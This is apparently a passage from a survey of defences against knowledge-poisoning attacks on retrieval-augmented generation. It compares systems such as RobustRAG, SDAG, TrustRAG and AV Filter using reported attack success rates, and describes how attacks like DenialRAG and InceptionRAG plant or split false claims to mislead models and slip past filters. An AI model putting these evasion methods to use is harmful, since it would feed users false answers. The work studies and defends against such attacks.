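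The grouping of answers may also have contributed. Qian's system treats two answers as the same if their vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.85. Two sentences that differ only in a date could well exceed that threshold, so the false answer might be grouped with the true one.

One of the two retrieval defences added a keyword search to the usual vector search. The other was a reranker, a second model that reads each document together with the question and scores it again. The reranker alone lowered the attack success rate from 57.5% to 46.8%, but attackers who adapted to it raised the rate to 51.2%. With both retrieval defences, the rate was 41.5%, or 44.1% when attackers adapted. Qian didn't test an attack adapted to the vote. Such an attacker would only need to choose questions on which honest documents rarely agree, without using cleverer wording.

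### Cordon-MAS: keeping raw documents from the answering agent

In RobustRAG, the model still reads each planted document in full. *Cordon-MAS* describes a system in which the model that writes the answer never reads any retrieved document. The work is divided among four agents, each a language model with its own task and restricted inputs:

- The Extractor reads the documents and turns them into short factual claims, each labelled with its source.
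- The Auditor compares the claims and rejects suspicious ones.
- The Gate decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.
- The Synthesizer writes the answer from the approved claims.

This division exists because a model may notice a contradiction and still repeat the false claim. In one test on two datasets, a prompt to look for contradictions lowered the attack success rate only from 34% to 24%, and the model sometimes endorsed false claims after its reasoning had identified the conflict. The Synthesizer never receives the documents' text, so their tone and any instructions hidden in them can't influence it.

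This separation is the only part of the design that holds no matter what the attacker writes, but it doesn't ensure that the claims are true. If a planted page says research has shown that coltsfoot helps with sleep, the Extractor drops the appeal to research but keeps the claim about coltsfoot. An attacker can also try to influence the Extractor itself, because it is a language model that reads the raw page.

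Whether a false claim reaches the Synthesizer depends mainly on the Auditor, which calculates a risk score for each claim:

R = I × (1 − S)

I measures how much the answer would change without the claim. S is the share of other documents' claims about the same subject that agree with it. The Auditor rejects claims with R above 0.65. A false claim from a single planted document might have I = 0.8 and S = 0, which gives R = 0.8, so the Auditor rejects it. If the attacker plants enough supporting documents to raise S to 0.5, R falls to 0.4 and the claim passes. A true fact that appears on only one page can have the same I and S as the single planted claim, and the Auditor rejects it too.

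The main test used DeepSeek's chat model and about 50 questions from each of five datasets. The average attack success rate was 2.1%, compared with 27.5% for ordinary RAG and 14.3% for RobustRAG. The comparison may be unfair to RobustRAG. The sample outputs mention only two groups of documents, and if the main test also used two, a single planted document could corrupt half the vote.

Removing individual agents shows more clearly where the protection comes from. In those runs, the full system had an average ASR of 6%. This rose to 29% without the Gate and 41% without the Auditor, both higher than ordinary RAG's 27.5% in the main test. The Synthesizer read no raw documents in any of these runs, so keeping documents away from it gave little protection unless another agent judged the claims.

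The ASR may also be low partly because the Extractor misses claims. It found claims in only 28% of the retrieved planted documents, and *Cordon-MAS* acknowledges that a better Extractor could let more false claims through.

Attackers who planted several documents with matching false claims got past the Auditor 70.3% of the time and past the whole system 63.3% of the time. The designers responded by having the Auditor also judge whether claims were plausible, based on what the model learned in training. With this addition, attacks using five CorruptRAG documents per question still succeeded 26% of the time on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, compared with 62% against ordinary RAG. On Natural Questions, the rates were 0% and 10%. The extra check helps only when the model knows the subject, a limitation shared by Astute RAG and TrustRAG.

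Without an attack, the system answered only 60% of questions, and only 40% on HotpotQA, where the Extractor has trouble connecting facts because it reads each document separately. When it answered, it was right more often than ordinary RAG, but it gave slightly fewer correct answers over all questions, about 49% compared with 53%. It also cost 2.8 times as much to run. The samples are small, and the system's ASR on SciFact was 2.0% in one sample and 26.5% in another.

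### SDAG: stopping documents from reading each other

Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, separate documents inside the model. Language models use a mechanism called attention, which lets each token draw on the tokens before it. In ordinary RAG, the tokens of the third document draw on the first two documents, so one document can change how the model represents another. Their method, SDAG, blocks this. A token r can draw on an earlier token c only if

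- c belongs to the instructions at the start of the prompt,
- r belongs to the question or the answer, or
- r and c belong to the same document.

SDAG still processes all the documents in one model call. It guarantees only that no document can directly alter the model's representation of another. When processing the question and generating the answer, the model can still draw on every document, including the planted one, so it has to resolve any conflicts between them. SDAG has no robustness certificate.

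It still lowered the ASR a good deal. The table shows the ASR for Llama 8B without and with SDAG, using *PoisonedRAG* texts placed directly in the retrieved set.

| Planted documents | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 68% → 41% | 47% → 20% | 41% → 17% |
| 1 of 10 | 66% → 28% | 41% → 11% | 36% → 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 77% → 63% | 62% → 46% | 52% → 39% |
| 3 of 10 | 82% → 67% | 66% → 49% | 55% → 43% |

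SDAG works best against a single planted document, where RAGDefender is weak. With one planted document among five on HotpotQA, RAGDefender had an ASR of 70%, no better than ordinary RAG. The two can also be used together. With three planted documents among ten on HotpotQA, adding SDAG to RAGDefender lowered the ASR from 38% to 26%.

Dekel and colleagues say SDAG helps partly because it stops a planted document from distorting the model's representations of honest ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the single-document tests above they put the planted document last, just before the question. The model attends only to earlier text, so the planted document could not have affected the representations of the honest ones even without SDAG. In a separate comparison on Natural Questions, SDAG lowered the ASR from 45% to 27% with the planted document last and from 42% to 28% with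 it first. SDAG also stops the honest documents from affecting the representation of the planted one, which may matter just as much, or the model may give the last document less weight.

Attackers can do better against SDAG by making a planted document resemble the honest ones. On Natural Questions, choosing the planted text closest in meaning to the honest documents raised the attack success rate against SDAG from 17% to 23%, while the rate against ordinary RAG stayed at about 42%. Dekel and colleagues also tested attackers who could read the honest documents or revise their text after seeing SDAG's answer. These attacks still succeeded less often against SDAG than against ordinary RAG, but the researchers acknowledge that other adaptive attacks remain possible.

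SDAG can combine facts from several documents because the answer can draw on all of them, though it does this slightly less well than an ordinary model. On HotpotQA questions with only the relevant honest documents, accuracy fell from 78% to 71% for Llama, from 78% to 75% for Qwen and from 79% to 73% for Mistral. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raised these figures to 92%, 79% and 80%, but the ordinary models didn't get the same training, so part of the gain may be unrelated to SDAG. Because SDAG changes the model's attention directly, only operators who run the model themselves can use it.

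## The DenialRAG experiment: one planted document against five defences

Designers usually test a defence on attacks, models and questions they chose themselves, so results from different papers are hard to compare. *DenialRAG*, an August 2026 study by Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, tests InstructRAG, Astute RAG, TrustRAG and RobustRAG against the same attacks on the same questions. It also tests a fifth defence, Paraphrase, which rewords the user's question before retrieval and so isn't strictly a post-retrieval defence.

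The attacker plants one document of at most 100 words. They know the question, the correct answer and the wrong answer they want, but know nothing about the retriever, the answering model, the other documents or the defence. The system fetches five documents per question. Zhurekbay and colleagues used 100 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, and kept only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. They attacked eight models without a defence and six of those with each defence. An attack succeeded if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the reply.

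### Naming the true answer in order to dismiss it

Earlier single-document attacks mostly avoid stating the correct answer, because mentioning it might trigger the model's existing knowledge. DenialRAG states the correct answer, rejects it and gives a reason to prefer the false one, so the document itself supplies a resolution to the conflict between the two answers.

The study compares DenialRAG with four other attacks. The simplest is a single PoisonedRAG text, which only states the wrong answer. CorruptRAG-AK presents the correct answer as out of date. AuthChain, which Chang, Li and colleagues proposed in *One Shot Dominance*, backs the wrong answer with invented experts or institutions. The fourth attack is a prompt injection.

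Without a defence, DenialRAG was the strongest attack on Mistral 7B, with an ASR of 89% on Natural Questions, 94% on HotpotQA and 86% on MS-MARCO. Prompt injection was stronger on GPT-5.2, with an ASR of 91% to 99%, and CorruptRAG-AK was stronger on GPT-5.5, with 69% to 91% compared with 31% to 44% for DenialRAG. Whether injected instructions or false content works better therefore seems to depend on the model.

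DenialRAG also lost more of its effect on stronger models than the other attacks did. Its average ASR was 84% on the four cheaper models and 53% on the four the study classes as frontier models, while CorruptRAG-AK fell only from 77% to 65%. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a strong model can check a flat contradiction against what it learned in training. A claim that the facts have changed is harder to check that way, because the change may be missing from the model's training data.

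To find out what made the attack work, the researchers removed or altered parts of the planted text and measured the average ASR on four models. Without the denial, the ASR was 58.5% instead of 79.0% on Natural Questions, 52.0% instead of 70.2% on MS-MARCO and 64.2% instead of 76.8% on HotpotQA. On Natural Questions, the ASR was 70.8% when the denial didn't name the correct answer, and 75.8% when the denial was a single sentence without the longer explanation. So the denial itself seems to matter more than the quality of the explanation, at least on that dataset. On MS-MARCO, cutting the explanation lowered the ASR by about seven points.

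Adding honest documents did little to weaken the attack. On Natural Questions, the ASR was 87% for Mistral and 86% for Llama 3.1 8B when the planted document was the only one, and 93% and 83% when it was one of 20. Many of the other 19 probably didn't contain the correct answer, and the planted document was written to dismiss that answer in case any of them did.

### Two defences that depend on the model

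The table shows the ASR of DenialRAG on Natural Questions.

| Model | No defence | Paraphrase | InstructRAG | Astute RAG | TrustRAG | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 78% | 86% | 77% | 53% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 72% | 81% | 52% | 50% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 76% | 46% | 33% | 48% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79% | 64% | 18% | 68% | 41% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 55% | 19% | 8% | 36% | 15% |
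| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 60% | 52% | 28% | 62% | 26% | 8% |

Each figure comes from 100 questions, so a rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.098

or 10 points either way. The fall from 89% to 86% for Mistral with InstructRAG could easily be chance. The fall from 69% to 19% for GPT-5.2 could not.

InstructRAG, which has the model examine its documents in writing before it answers, barely helped the two small open models but helped the newer ones a great deal. This adds support to the weak older evidence that better models are better judges of documents. But without InstructRAG's instructions, GPT-5.2 gave the attacker's answer 69% of the time, so a capable model doesn't necessarily scrutinise its documents unprompted.

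InstructRAG also had a larger effect than earlier tests of warnings would suggest. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, it lowered the ASR of CorruptRAG-AK from 79% to 41%, whereas the warning in the MIRAGE tests lowered the same model's rate by about five percentage points. The experiments used different attacks, questions and defence wording. *DenialRAG* describes InstructRAG as sceptical instructions added to the prompt and doesn't mention the original method's worked examples or fine-tuning, so its experiment may have used a simplified version.

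Astute RAG, in which the model compares the documents with what it learned in training, protected GPT-5.2 well. The ASR was between 4% and 12% across all five attacks and all three question sets. The defence hardly worked on DeepSeek-V4-flash. The ASR for DenialRAG on Natural Questions rose from 60% to 62%, and Astute RAG did not lower the ASR on that model by more than nine points in any setting.

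A model's age or general ability doesn't explain this pattern. GPT-5-mini is newer than GPT-4o-mini but benefited much less from Astute RAG, though more from InstructRAG. Llama did better with Astute RAG than with InstructRAG, and DeepSeek did the reverse. The models may differ in how much relevant information they retain from training, or in how readily they use it, but Zhurekbay and colleagues didn't test either explanation. An operator would have to test each defence on the model in use.

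Some of the large reductions may also consist of refusals, but the study reports no accuracy for the defended systems that would show this.

### TrustRAG and the counting of mentions

TrustRAG looks weak in this experiment. On HotpotQA with GPT-4o-mini, the ASR was 60% for PoisonedRAG, 62% for DenialRAG, 64% for AuthChain, 75% for CorruptRAG-AK and 82% for prompt injection. Without a defence, the rates were between 65% and 89%. Clustering is weak against a single planted document, but TrustRAG's second stage should have made up for that.

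Other researchers found far lower rates against TrustRAG. For prompt injection on HotpotQA with Llama 3.1 8B, Zhurekbay and colleagues measured an ASR of 81%, while Jung and colleagues measured 7.9%. For a single PoisonedRAG text on Natural Questions, again with Llama, Zhurekbay and colleagues measured 47%. TrustRAG's designers reported 9% for both stages together and 50% for the clustering alone, so the second stage may have contributed little in the version Zhurekbay and colleagues tested. Outsiders can't check this until the team releases its code, which it plans to do once a venue accepts the paper.

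The scoring may be just as important, because a text search also counts replies that mention the attacker's answer only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026) measured this effect in *Prevented is Not Protected*. They attacked Llama 3 8B with one PoisonedRAG text per question and scored the same replies twice, first with a text search and then with GPT-4o-mini judging whether each reply endorsed the attacker's answer. The defences were adapted to a common setup, so they aren't exact reproductions. The table gives counts out of 100 replies.

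| System | HotpotQA: no attack, search | HotpotQA: attack, search | HotpotQA: attack, judge | Natural Questions: no attack, search | Natural Questions: attack, search | Natural Questions: attack, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17 | 60 | 35 | 2 | 64 | 42 |
| Cautionary prompt | 4 | 72 | 61 | 1 | 70 | 55 |
| TrustRAG | 29 | 60 | 11 | 11 | 46 | 7 |
| RobustRAG | 7 | 60 | 34 | 3 | 42 | 20 |

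TrustRAG did no better than having no defence on HotpotQA when measured by text search, but it was the best of the three defences by the judge's count. Its replies are long, with a median of about 170 words on ordinary questions, so they have more room to mention an answer without accepting it. Dahal and Xiong read 20 replies in which TrustRAG seemed to have introduced the attacker's answer where the undefended system hadn't given it. Only six endorsed that answer, and the other 14 questioned or rejected the poisoned evidence.

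The judge gave no clear verdict on another ten TrustRAG replies on HotpotQA, so the true count could be as high as 21 even if its other verdicts were right. Its clear verdicts on endorsement matched those of human readers in 64 of 69 cases.

The cautionary prompt, a short instruction to be careful about unreliable evidence, did worse than no defence on both datasets, by either way of counting. It is much simpler than InstructRAG, but the result fits with how little InstructRAG helped small models in the DenialRAG experiment.

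A text search can also miss successful attacks. *PURPOSE* (2026) describes such errors under a rule that counts an attack as failed whenever the reply contains the correct answer. The rule misses replies that give both answers, or whose false answer happens to include the words of the true one. Dekel and colleagues rescored their SDAG experiments with a language model and found the same overall pattern as with text matching, though the values differed. But the model still counted any reply that included the attacker's answer as a successful attack, so it wouldn't have distinguished replies that endorsed that answer from replies that only mentioned it.

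This problem could affect DenialRAG more than most attacks, because a document that sets two answers against each other may well lead a careful model to include both in its output. The 60% to 82% range for TrustRAG is therefore best read as how often the attacker's answer appeared. The share of users who would have been misled may be much lower.

### RobustRAG gives nearly the same rate for every attack

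RobustRAG, which answers from each document separately and counts votes, had the lowest rates in most settings. Its rates also barely changed with the attack, as the results for Mistral 7B show.

| Attack | Natural Questions: no defence | Natural Questions: RobustRAG | HotpotQA: no defence | HotpotQA: RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, one text | 68% | 18% | 73% | 39% |
| AuthChain | 87% | 20% | 86% | 36% |
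| Prompt injection | 50% | 16% | 57% | 34% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 77% | 16% | 85% | 37% |
| DenialRAG | 89% | 17% | 94% | 37% |

Without a defence, the attacks' results on Natural Questions differed by up to 39 points. With RobustRAG they differed by at most four, which could easily be due to chance. Xiang and colleagues had seen something similar in their own tests with ten documents. With Mistral on Natural Questions, the keyword algorithm reduced the ASR of prompt injection from 85% to 11% and that of PoisonedRAG from 37% to 12%.

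One possible explanation is that some of these answers had nothing to do with the attack. A model sometimes gives the attacker's chosen answer by mistake, or mentions it in passing, and such replies would count as successes whichever document the attacker planted. A test without an attack would show how common these replies are, but *DenialRAG* reports no results from such a test for any defence.

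Dahal and Xiong report that, with no attack, the attacker's answer appeared in 3 of 100 replies from their version of RobustRAG on Natural Questions and in 7 of 100 on HotpotQA. If the same rates applied to Mistral in the DenialRAG experiment, they would account for about 3 of the 17 points on Natural Questions and 7 of the 37 on HotpotQA. The true share could be smaller, because Zhurekbay and colleagues removed questions that the system got wrong without an attack. This is only a rough guide, because the two experiments used different models and different versions of RobustRAG.

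The voting itself probably explains most of the pattern. A planted document only has to produce its own vote, and DenialRAG's did so 87% of the time when it was the only document given to Mistral. If the other attacks do this about as often, they should all succeed on the same questions, those where the honest documents produce few votes for the right answer.

This would also explain why RobustRAG did worse on HotpotQA, where many genuine documents produce no vote but the planted one answers the whole question. Llama's rates on HotpotQA were between 38% and 44%. Zhurekbay and colleagues don't specify whether they used the keyword algorithm. If they did, using only five documents may have made matters worse, because the algorithm's original threshold gives little protection with so few answers.

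RobustRAG's low rates may have come with more unanswered questions. In one set of 200 questions without an attack, the version that Dahal and Xiong tested abstained on 86 before it had any answers to combine. They also found that RobustRAG's measured ASR depended heavily on how much of each reply they kept. An early version of their software saved only the first line, which gave a count of 23 successful attacks on HotpotQA with one planted text. With the full replies, the count was 60.

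### An attacker who doesn't know the defence

The attacker in the DenialRAG experiment doesn't know which defence, if any, is in place, so the results don't measure how well the defences would work against attackers who adapt to them.

Even so, the results suggest that an attacker who knows the target's model and defence could do much better just by choosing the best of the five published attacks, without writing a new one. If the target uses GPT-5-mini with TrustRAG, switching from DenialRAG to prompt injection would raise the ASR on Natural Questions from 41% to 72%. With Llama and Astute RAG, DenialRAG is the better choice, since it reached 52% and prompt injection only 9%. Against RobustRAG, switching attacks would gain almost nothing, and the attacker would do better to target a different question.

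Another limit is that the experiment leaves out the newest flagship models and all models from Anthropic and Google. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 only without a defence, and CorruptRAG-AK succeeded against it on 91% of the HotpotQA questions. Astute RAG might protect GPT-5.5 as well as it protected GPT-5.2, but its poor results with GPT-5-mini make that hard to predict.

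## AV Filter: looking for documents that draw too much attention

AV Filter measures how much attention the model pays to each document while it writes the answer, and removes documents that draw an unusually large share. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) tested their own filter against attackers who knew they faced it, unlike those in the DenialRAG experiment.

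### Why influence should leave a trace

Suppose nine of ten documents support one answer, but the model gives another that only the tenth supports. The tenth document must have influenced the answer more than the others did, or the model would have given their answer. An attacker can change the document's tone and wording, but the attack still needs that unusual influence to work. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that a few planted documents can't both outweigh a benign majority and stay perfectly hidden.

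The argument holds only if some of the honest documents answer the question. Otherwise, a planted document has no competing answer to outweigh. Influence also isn't in itself a sign of poisoning, because when only one honest page contains the answer, a good response depends almost entirely on that page.

To say exactly what "hidden" means, the paper defines a game. A referee picks a question and fetches an honest set of documents. The attacker plants documents to produce a second, poisoned set. The referee gives the defender both sets in random order, and the defender has to say which is poisoned. Guessing wins half the time, so the defender's advantage is the distance from one half:

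advantage = | P(defender wins) − ½ |

An advantage of 0 means the defender does no better than guessing, and 0.5 means it is always right. An attack is τ-stealthy if no defender with realistic computing power can get an advantage above τ. Finding one such defender with an advantage above τ therefore proves that the attack isn't τ-stealthy. If a defender fails, another might still succeed, so a single failure proves little.

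The defender in the paper picks the set in which the model spreads its attention less evenly over the documents. Against attacks that had fooled an undefended system, it won 78% of the time on average, an advantage of 0.28. Its win rate ranged from 99% in some settings to 41% for PoisonedRAG texts with Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, which is worse than guessing. The game is also easier than filtering in deployment, where the filter gets only one set of documents and has no clean copy to compare it with.

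### From attention to a filter

SDAG, the defence that stops documents from reading each other, changes where attention can go. AV Filter leaves attention alone and measures it. When a language model produces a token, it assigns a weight to every earlier token, and these weights add up to 1. It does this many times over, in parallel units called heads and in successive layers, and Choudhary and colleagues average the weights over all of them. Let A[i, j] be the average weight that answer token i gives to input token j. Each document d then gets a score and a share:

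S(d) = sum of A[i, j] over all answer tokens i and the α most attended tokens j in d

share(d) = S(d) / (sum of S over all the retrieved documents)

This share is the Normalized Passage Attention Score. The researchers tried α = 5, α = 10 and all tokens. Counting a fixed number of tokens keeps a long document from collecting more attention just by being long. A few tokens often carry most of the signal. In one example, a user asks how many of the Sagrada Família's six central towers are complete, and a planted page gives the wrong number. Some individual tokens on that page, including the wrong number, each drew more attention than many of the legitimate pages did in total.

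The filter first sorts the documents by attention, because models pay slightly more attention to whatever comes last. It then calculates each document's share of the attention and the variance of those shares, which is their average squared distance from an even share. If the variance is above a threshold, the filter removes the document with the largest share and recalculates for the rest. It stops when the variance is low enough or when it has removed as many documents as the defender thinks an attacker could have planted. In the main tests, that limit was one document in ten.

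With ten documents and equal shares of 0.10, the variance is 0. If one document has a share of 0.46 and the other nine have 0.06 each, it is

(0.36² + 9 × 0.04²) / 10 = 0.0144

The researchers set the threshold at the average variance plus one standard deviation, measured on clean RealtimeQA results with Llama 2. On this scale the threshold is about 0.0026, so the filter would remove the document with the 0.46 share. If the other nine still had equal shares afterwards, the variance would fall to 0.

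The same arithmetic shows how much attention an attacker can take without crossing the threshold, assuming the planted documents have equal shares and the honest ones split the rest equally.

| Planted documents among ten | Largest share for each | Largest share together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 18% | 53% |
| 4 | 16% | 65% |

Variance in attention is much better at revealing a single dominant document than a group. Four planted documents, though a minority, could together take nearly two thirds of the attention without being flagged by the filter.

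### What the filter assumes

Choudhary and colleagues state four assumptions:

- The attacker controls fewer than half of the retrieved documents.
- The honest documents agree on the right answer, and at least two of them support it.
- The defender can read attention weights, either from the answering model or from an open model that stands in for it.
- The attacker wants a particular false answer, and the planted text states or strongly implies it.

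The second assumption is the hardest to meet on obscure questions, where ReliabilityRAG is also weak. If only one honest document has the answer, it may draw the most attention, and the filter may remove it. The fourth assumption excludes attacks meant to change the style of an answer or extract private data.

### Results against existing attacks

The tests used 100 questions from each of four datasets: RealtimeQA in free-text form, RealtimeQA in multiple-choice form, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Each question came with ten documents, one of them planted. The five attacks included PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and prompt injection. The table gives accuracy and ASR for PoisonedRAG texts on the free-text RealtimeQA questions, with AV Filter counting all tokens. All five models are now old.

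| Model | No defence: accuracy / ASR | RobustRAG, keywords: accuracy / ASR | AV Filter: accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50% / 23% | 55% / 6% | 57% / 9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 57% / 17% | 53% / 5% | 57% / 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% / 29% | 57% / 6% | 57% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 46% / 17% | 37% / 3% | 53% / 9% |
| GPT-4o | 56% / 27% | 63% / 4% | 61% / 9% |

RobustRAG usually let fewer attacks through, but AV Filter was often more accurate because the model could read the remaining documents together instead of one at a time. This helped most on HotpotQA, where the ASR of PoisonedRAG against Mistral was 75% with no defence, 25% with RobustRAG's keyword algorithm and 14% with AV Filter. The two defences also work well together, with an average ASR of 1.2% when AV Filter ran first and the keyword algorithm ran on the remaining documents.

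When there was no attack, AV Filter lowered accuracy by four to six points on average. It removed a document from 24% of clean sets. Because it could remove only one of the ten documents in a set, this was about 2.4% of clean documents. On Natural Questions, it removed a document from 36% of clean sets. The filter removes the document the model was relying on most.

The best value of α depends on the attack, which a defender can't know in advance. Prompt injection against Llama 2, with Natural Questions passages from Wikipedia, had an ASR of 86% with no defence. AV Filter lowered this to 6% when counting ten tokens per document, but only to 46% when counting all tokens. The injected text is short, so it probably received less total attention than the Wikipedia passages around it. The difference was similar for CorruptRAG on RealtimeQA, where the ASR was 15% with five tokens and 39% with all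 tokens.

For PoisonedRAG texts, counting all tokens often worked better than counting fewer, possibly in part because the researchers repeated the false content twice in each planted document, making it about twice as long as an honest passage. In the distinguishing game on multiple-choice RealtimeQA with Llama 2, the defender won 70% of the time with five tokens and 99% with all of them. Kumar and Sahaym list this repetition among the construction cues that could make a detector look better than it is, though they didn't re-run AV Filter. Length can't fully explain the filter's success, because it also caught nearly all the injected texts on RealtimeQA, which were no longer than the honest passages.

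### When the answering model is closed

Companies that sell access to a model rarely let customers read its attention weights. So for GPT-4o, the researchers ran the same documents through Mistral 7B and filtered them by its attention weights. This lowered the attack success rate from 27% to 9% (see table).

The substitution works as long as the same text influences both models. A document that misled GPT-4o but not Mistral might not produce an unusual attention pattern in Mistral. Using an open model also helps the attacker, who can run it to see how much attention a draft document would draw. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this with GPT-4o.

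### Attention is only a proxy

The argument from influence shows that a successful planted document must have affected the answer, but not that attention weights will reveal the effect. Choudhary and colleagues use attention because the model already calculates it and because, in their tests, attackers who ignored it tended to leave traces in it. They say they don't treat it as a causal measure.

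Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, found a similar pattern separately. They fetched five documents per question, replaced two with PoisonedRAG texts, and measured how widely Llama 3.1 8B spread its attention, using entropy:

H = − sum of w × ln(w) over the documents, where w is a document's share of attention

Lower entropy means more concentrated attention. In the ten-document example, entropy falls from 2.30 with equal shares to 1.88 when one document gets 0.46 of the attention. Entropy was clearly lower when planted documents were present. The misled model was also more confident and more consistent across runs, so a check that flags uncertain answers would miss these attacks.

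Their detector, D-SCAN, is a simple classifier trained on entropy and related attention measures. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random poisoned case above a random clean one, was between 0.83 and 0.93 on three datasets. These results call for some caution because Kumar and Sahaym found that the planted texts had 119 to 162 words, while the genuine ones had exactly 100. Word count alone separated them with an AUC of 0.999. D-SCAN adjusts its attention scores for length, but a trained classifier could still pick up length-related differences. Ren and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attacker.

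D-SCAN also detected planted documents that had failed to change the answer. A defender would want that, but it suggests that a document can draw a lot of attention without deciding the answer. If so, a document might also decide the answer while drawing little attention.

A more direct way to measure a document's influence is to remove it and see how the answer changes. *RAGuard* (2026) describes a defence that answers the question once more for each document, with that document left out, and removes documents whose effect on the answer is abnormal. This takes ten extra answers for ten documents, while AV Filter uses attention weights the model has already calculated. It could also miss two planted documents that give the same false answer, because removing either one would change little.

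### Attackers who try to spread the attention

Choudhary and colleagues built attacks to get past AV Filter. Their attacker knew the question, the honest documents and the model's internals. Starting from a PoisonedRAG text, an automated search changed the wording so that the model would still give the false answer but spread its attention more evenly. These aims conflict, because the words that push the model towards the false answer tend to be the ones that draw its attention.

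The test covered 12 settings, combining two models (Llama 2 and Mistral 7B), three datasets and two search methods. It used 20 questions from each dataset, giving priority to those on which earlier attacks had worked. The ASR ranged from 10% to 35% and averaged 22.08%. With 20 questions per setting, one success changes the ASR by five percentage points, and the 95% margin of error for the 35% figure is about 21 points either way.

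The 22% isn't directly comparable with the 7% average for ordinary PoisonedRAG texts against the filter with the same models and datasets, because the questions differ. The 7% covers all 100 questions per dataset, including many on which the attack would have failed with no defence. A better comparison uses another of the paper's measurements, in which the filter failed to remove an average of about 19% of the PoisonedRAG texts that had fooled the undefended system in these settings. If most of those went on to fool the model again, attackers who didn't adapt would have done about as well as the ones who searched for hours. This is only a rough estimate, because the two tests placed the planted documents differently and some of the 20 questions may not have been earlier successes. The ASR of the original texts on the same 20 questions would settle the comparison, but the paper doesn't give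 it.

Choudhary and colleagues read the result as evidence of a trade-off between stealth and effectiveness. Hiding from the filter weakened the attack and took an average of between 1.7 and 5.2 hours per question, about a thousand times as long as writing an ordinary PoisonedRAG text. They consider such attacks impractical at scale, especially since real attackers seldom have access to the model and the exact documents.

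Needing five hours of computing per question would hinder someone who wants to poison thousands of questions, but an attacker who cares about only one, such as whether a company's product is safe, can probably spare the time. On the open web, they can also run the search themselves and read most of the legitimate documents. Getting access to the model is a real obstacle when the operator keeps it private, but much less of one when the filter uses a public model in its place.

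The more serious objection concerns what a failed search can prove. The best text an attacker finds shows that at least that much success is possible:

highest possible ASR ≥ ASR of the best attack found

A search that fails may mean that no good text exists or that the search was poor. If the searches here did barely better than unadapted texts, they tell us little about which it was. The result does show that two known methods, given a good deal of computing time, didn't easily break the filter, but 35% isn't an upper limit. (A later section covers what an adaptive test should include.)

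A newer attack, *InceptionRAG*, splits the false claim between two documents, neither of which states it, and leaves the model to put them together. On Natural Questions, the attack had an ASR of 72.3% against AV Filter and got past it 90.4% of the time. Earlier attacks in the same tests reached an ASR of at most 16.7%. Larger models were more vulnerable, apparently because they are better at drawing the inference.

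This attack is consistent with the argument from influence, since the two documents together must still have affected the answer more than the honest ones did. But AV Filter looks for one document that stands out, and by the arithmetic above, two documents can together take 40% of the attention, while one could take only 25%. The attack also violates the filter's fourth assumption, because no single document links the false answer to the question. Removing either document should break the chain of reasoning, so a check that judged documents in pairs might do better, but it would have to consider 45 pairs among ten documents, and many honest pairs also belong together.

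Choudhary and colleagues do not rule out this kind of failure. They think the trade-off between stealth and effectiveness is fundamental, but add that a signal can exist without being feasible to detect. It remains an open question whether an attacker could spread influence in a way that no practical amount of computing could uncover.

### CEG-RAG: reading a reranker's activations

*Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) describes CEG-RAG, a defence that examines a different model at an earlier stage. This model is the reranker, which gives each retrieved document a new relevance score. A trained detector uses the reranker's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to that score, to judge whether the retrieved set contains poison and which passages are responsible. CEG-RAG then replaces the suspicious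 passages with others, so the model that writes the answer still gets the same amount of text.

On MS-MARCO, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, CEG-RAG recognised more than 85% of poisoned sets and located more than 88.4% of the poisoned passages. Moradi and colleagues describe its false positive rate as very low. It reduced the attack success rate by 88.74% on average. An operator can use it with a closed answering model, because it needs access only to the reranker's internals.

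The argument from influence doesn't support CEG-RAG, however. The reranker runs before there is an answer, so its activations can't show which document shaped the answer. They can only show that a passage resembles the poisoned passages in the training data, and an attacker who wrote differently might avoid that resemblance. The paper's abstract reports results under "a poisoning attack" and with different rerankers, but mentions no adaptive attacker. The results therefore don't show how CEG-RAG would perform against someone who could run the same reranker and test drafts on it.

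*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, from the same 2026 machine learning conference as AV Filter, finds that reranking can make earlier attacks much less effective and proposes a stronger attack on systems that use it. An attack that gets a high relevance score may still fail to produce ordinary-looking activations. To succeed against CEG-RAG, an attacker would need a passage that does both and also misleads the answering model.

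## RAGSentinel: looking for outliers in an encoder's hidden states

Like CEG-RAG, RAGSentinel judges documents by the internal state of a model other than the one that answers, but it doesn't need training on poisoned examples. Quan and colleagues designed it because they think an attacker can imitate anything a defence reads from the text. They argue that a false assertion leaves "a geometric trace in representation space that text-level optimization cannot erase".

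RAGSentinel looks for this trace in a surrogate encoder, a separate model that the defender runs only to judge documents. The default is BGE-M3, a public model that turns texts into vectors for search. The defender doesn't need access to the answering model's internals, since RAGSentinel only sends it text. *RevPRAG* (2024) describes an earlier detector that reads the answering model's activations and must be trained on poisoned examples to learn which patterns to flag.

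### How RAGSentinel scores documents

The encoder reads the question alone, then reads it again with each document in turn. Each reading produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers from the encoder's last layer. If h₀ is the state for the question alone and hᵢ the state for the question with document i, the document has caused a shift of

δᵢ = hᵢ − h₀

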